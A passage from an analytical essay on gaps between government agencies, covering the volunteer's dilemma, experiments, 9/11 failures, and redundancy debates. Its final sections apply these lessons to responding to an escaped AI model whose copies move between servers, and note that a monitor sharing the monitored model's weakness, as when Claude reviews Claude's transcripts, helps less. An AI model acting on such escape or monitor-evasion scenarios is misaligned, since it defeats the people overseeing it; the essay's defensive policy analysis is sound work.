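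Suppose that each of n agencies gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and that an agency that acts loses c, which is less than b. Acting therefore yields b − c for certain. An agency that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1) if each agency waits with probability q. Waiting is thus worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every agency behaves alike, acting and waiting must be worth the same, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n agencies wait is then q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

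If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, c/b is 0.2. With two agencies, each waits 20 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in 4 per cent of cases. With five, each waits 67 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in about 13 per cent of cases. As the number of agencies grows, the share of cases in which nobody acts approaches 20 per cent.

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular agency always acts and the rest never do. These never leave a threat unattended, but the agencies can reach one only if they all know which agency is supposed to act. This is the best theoretical argument for naming a lead agency in advance.

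The formula assumes that the agencies are identical, know about the threat, choose at the same moment without talking, and can each solve the problem alone. Real agencies break all of these assumptions. The Yamanashi police did not know what the Nagano police knew. The CIA could find Mihdhar abroad but needed the FBI to follow him in California, so one volunteer was not enough. Officials can telephone each other, and a minister can order one of them to act. An agency may also gain very little compared with the country from preventing an attack, because it gets little credit for one that never happens. The figures of 4 and 13 per cent therefore illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how often governments fail.

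Experiments support only part of the theory. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the 301 who showed they understood the payoffs. When acting cost half the benefit, 39 per cent of students in pairs waited, where the theory predicts 50 per cent. In groups of five, 72 per cent waited, against a prediction of 84 per cent. If these students were matched at random, nobody would act in about 15 per cent of pairs and 19 per cent of groups of five. With roughly 30 students in each condition, that difference means little. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. Adding agencies may therefore make each one less likely to act without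 making the government as a whole less likely to respond.

Diekmann's more useful result is for players who lose different amounts by acting. The theory oddly predicts that if three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the two non-swimmers are more likely to jump in. But when students played in pairs where one would lose 10 points by acting and the other 50, only 5 per cent of those facing the smaller loss waited. When the losses were 40 and 50 points, the student facing the smaller loss waited 33 per cent of the time in pairs and 70 per cent in groups of five, more often than the others in those groups. A small advantage seems to be enough to show who should act in a pair, but not in a larger group. An AI company following the American guidance of October 2026 might notify five or six offices, none of which is clearly the best placed to act.

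*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) describes a version of the dilemma in which players can see what the others are doing and must decide how long to wait, while delay itself does harm. The White House's wait for the CIA's conclusion after the *Cole* bombing resembles this version, as does the silence between Jane and Dave at the New York meeting of June 2001. Still, how agencies understood their own jobs explains more of these cases than the dilemma does, because in many of them officials did not think the task was theirs to take on.

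### How well the remedies worked

Narrow changes in the law have had the clearest results where the law was the real obstacle. After the 2016 change to the warrant rules, the FBI cleaned hacked computers in several operations. Japan's 1996 amendment removed the need to wait for a crime in Tokyo, though no comparable case has tested it. The Patriot Act lowered the wall, but much of the wall came from people misunderstanding the rules, and clearer instructions might have removed a good deal of it without Congress.

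Joint task forces also have a fairly good record. The one in Key West lets agencies cooperate without merging their powers, and it contributed to the record seizures of 2025 despite a shortage of ships. The 9/11 Commission was less satisfied with task forces that a single agency builds around its own mission, because that agency defines the problem before it asks for help. By 2004 the FBI had such task forces in 84 places.

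Giving one agency two sets of powers works for the Coast Guard at sea. It worked less well at the FBI, which restricted contact between its intelligence and criminal investigators, and for Mexico's National Guard, which still needs detectives and prosecutors to get convictions. Dual powers seem to help when the same people can do the whole job in one place.

Naming a lead agency is easy but often achieves little. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA was "plainly the lead agency" against al-Qaeda before the attacks. Zegart counts 46 agencies working on counterterrorism at the time, without a common strategy or budget. George Tenet declared war on bin Laden in a December 1998 memo, yet on 11 September 2001 only five analysts were assigned to bin Laden. The Finnish police did better with the *Eagle S* because they led the investigation and could also seize the ship.

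When the Commission designed its counterterrorism centre, it foresaw that the centre's head could have "great nominal authority and little real power", so it wanted the head to have a say in choosing who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon. It also admired a 1986 law that required military officers to serve outside their own branch to win promotion, and credited it with changing the armed forces' culture. Such a rule addresses Wilson's problem more directly than reorganising agencies does, because it changes what ambitious people want to do. But a posting to another agency doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the case of the CIA official on loan to the FBI showed.

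Shared analysis centres have a weaker record. By 2004 the government had four large units analysing terrorism, with the FBI building another, and the Commission warned that there were too few experienced analysts to staff them all. The new counterterrorism centre later had the Christmas Day bomber's name in its database, but nobody acted on it. In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed 13 months of reports to Homeland Security from "fusion centers", where state and local police share information with federal officers. It found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The department disputed the findings, and a review of formal reports would have missed any tip that a centre gave directly to a local detective. Even so, pooling information seems to achieve little unless someone has to act on it.

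The merged department is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to defend on the evidence. Congress put 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security but left out the FBI and the CIA, so the merger did not change the boundary between those two, where Mihdhar's case had failed. GAO put the new department on its list of high-risk government operations in 2003 and later narrowed the entry, but the department's finances and computer systems were still listed in 2023. GAO was judging the department's management. A badly run department might still protect the border better than 22 separate agencies would have, but no evaluation has shown that this one does.

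### Why some overlap may be worth keeping

Many of these remedies try to leave one body in charge. The political scientist Martin Landau thought reformers were too eager to remove duplication. In one article, he describes a pilot who had trouble with the rudder but landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". On this view, a government with only one agency watching for a threat has no backup if that agency misses it.

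But overlapping agencies, unlike duplicate rudders, know about each other. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding guards to nuclear plants can make them less safe. Each added guard raises the chance that one of them is helping the attackers, and guards may relax because others are there. Managers may also take greater risks because they feel well protected.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that this is a warning and does not prove that more guards are harmful. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumes that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. Protection then rises well above the peak in Sagan's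 model and never collapses. With a 5 per cent reduction, it climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there. He adds that a guard who feels hopelessly outnumbered may run away. Nobody had published data showing which curve is right, so he recommended testing this in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage.

In these cases, overlap in detection helped more than overlap in responsibility. Hugging Face noticed the intruders while OpenAI was letting its test continue, and FireEye caught what the government's Einstein system had missed. Hugging Face and FireEye were each monitoring their own machines with their own tools. A second monitor helps less if it shares the first one's weakness, which is a problem when Claude reviews Claude's transcripts. After someone found a threat, having more agencies responsible for it mostly meant that more people could assume someone else was handling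 it.

### The price in liberty, and the missing successes

A stronger objection to closing gaps is that legislators created many of them to protect people from their own government. The remedies differ in how much of that protection they remove. A warrant to delete one malicious program shifts very little power between agencies, while letting the NSA search domestic servers would shift a great deal. Narrow remedies are therefore easier to justify on grounds of liberty as well as evidence, although enough narrow exceptions can together remove as much protection as a broad one.

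The cases may also exaggerate how much gaps matter. Threats chosen because they fit no single agency's mandate will all involve a gap, so its presence alone explains nothing. Most of these cases became famous because something went wrong, and they left behind inquiries and court files that make them easy to study. Successful cooperation, such as a customs officer passing a suspicious name to the right detective, rarely leaves such detailed records.

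Zegart first planned to compare agencies that had adapted well to the end of the Cold War with agencies that had not, but the officials and experts she asked could not name any that had adapted particularly well. She studied 11 September instead. Without a successful agency for comparison, it is hard to tell which of the CIA's faults caused the failure and which are common to all large organisations.

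The operation against the Russian router hackers and the removal of Gootloader both crossed the foreign–domestic divide and succeeded. The Kanagawa police failed in the Sakamoto case even though they did not have to cross any boundary. Crossing a jurisdictional boundary is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. A fair test would compare a random sample of cases that passed between agencies, including routine ones, with cases that stayed within one agency, but most of the records needed are secret.

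### What carries over to AI

The remedies most likely to work on an escaped AI are those that help people notice it and decide who should respond. Operators can test their own detection, and victims can keep logs, whatever the intruder is. A single office that takes the first call would reduce the volunteer's dilemma, in which each agency waits for another to act. The Key West method of handing over a target as it crosses a boundary should also work for copies that move between American and German servers, if the agencies agree beforehand who takes over and the operator helps them recognise the model. Warrants to clean hacked computers would be harder to use against an escaped AI, because the rule that allows them refers to a crime.

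Exercises would be an inexpensive way to test whether these remedies work. Nuclear regulators specify the size and skill of the attacking force that a plant must defeat, then send in a mock team. Governments could run a similar test with one specific scenario, such as an AI model's weights appearing on a rented server on a Friday night, and record who responds.

Reporting rules could also apply to AI companies, but companies may comply only on paper. Bach, Wegrich and Lodge describe how officials responded when governments told them to scrap two or three old regulations for every new one. The officials looked for defunct regulations to scrap, or reclassified new ones so that the rule did not apply. An AI company could similarly avoid reporting an incident by deciding that the agent had been following instructions. Outside checks on how companies classify incidents would make this harder.

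Davekasten suggests creating new agencies that want the unfamiliar jobs, such as handling threats from "superintelligent computer programs." He admits that he does not know how to get Congress to agree. A new agency would avoid the reluctance Wilson described, but would at first have to rely on the FBI for warrants and on the NSA for its view of foreign networks.

Remedies that depend on deterring or catching a person work poorly against an AI. Indictments, sanctions and terrorist designations can still affect people who help an AI or companies that test one carelessly, but governments could not count on them to deter the AI itself. Investigators would also lose one of their oldest methods against gangs, arresting a junior member and offering a shorter sentence in return for the names of the others.
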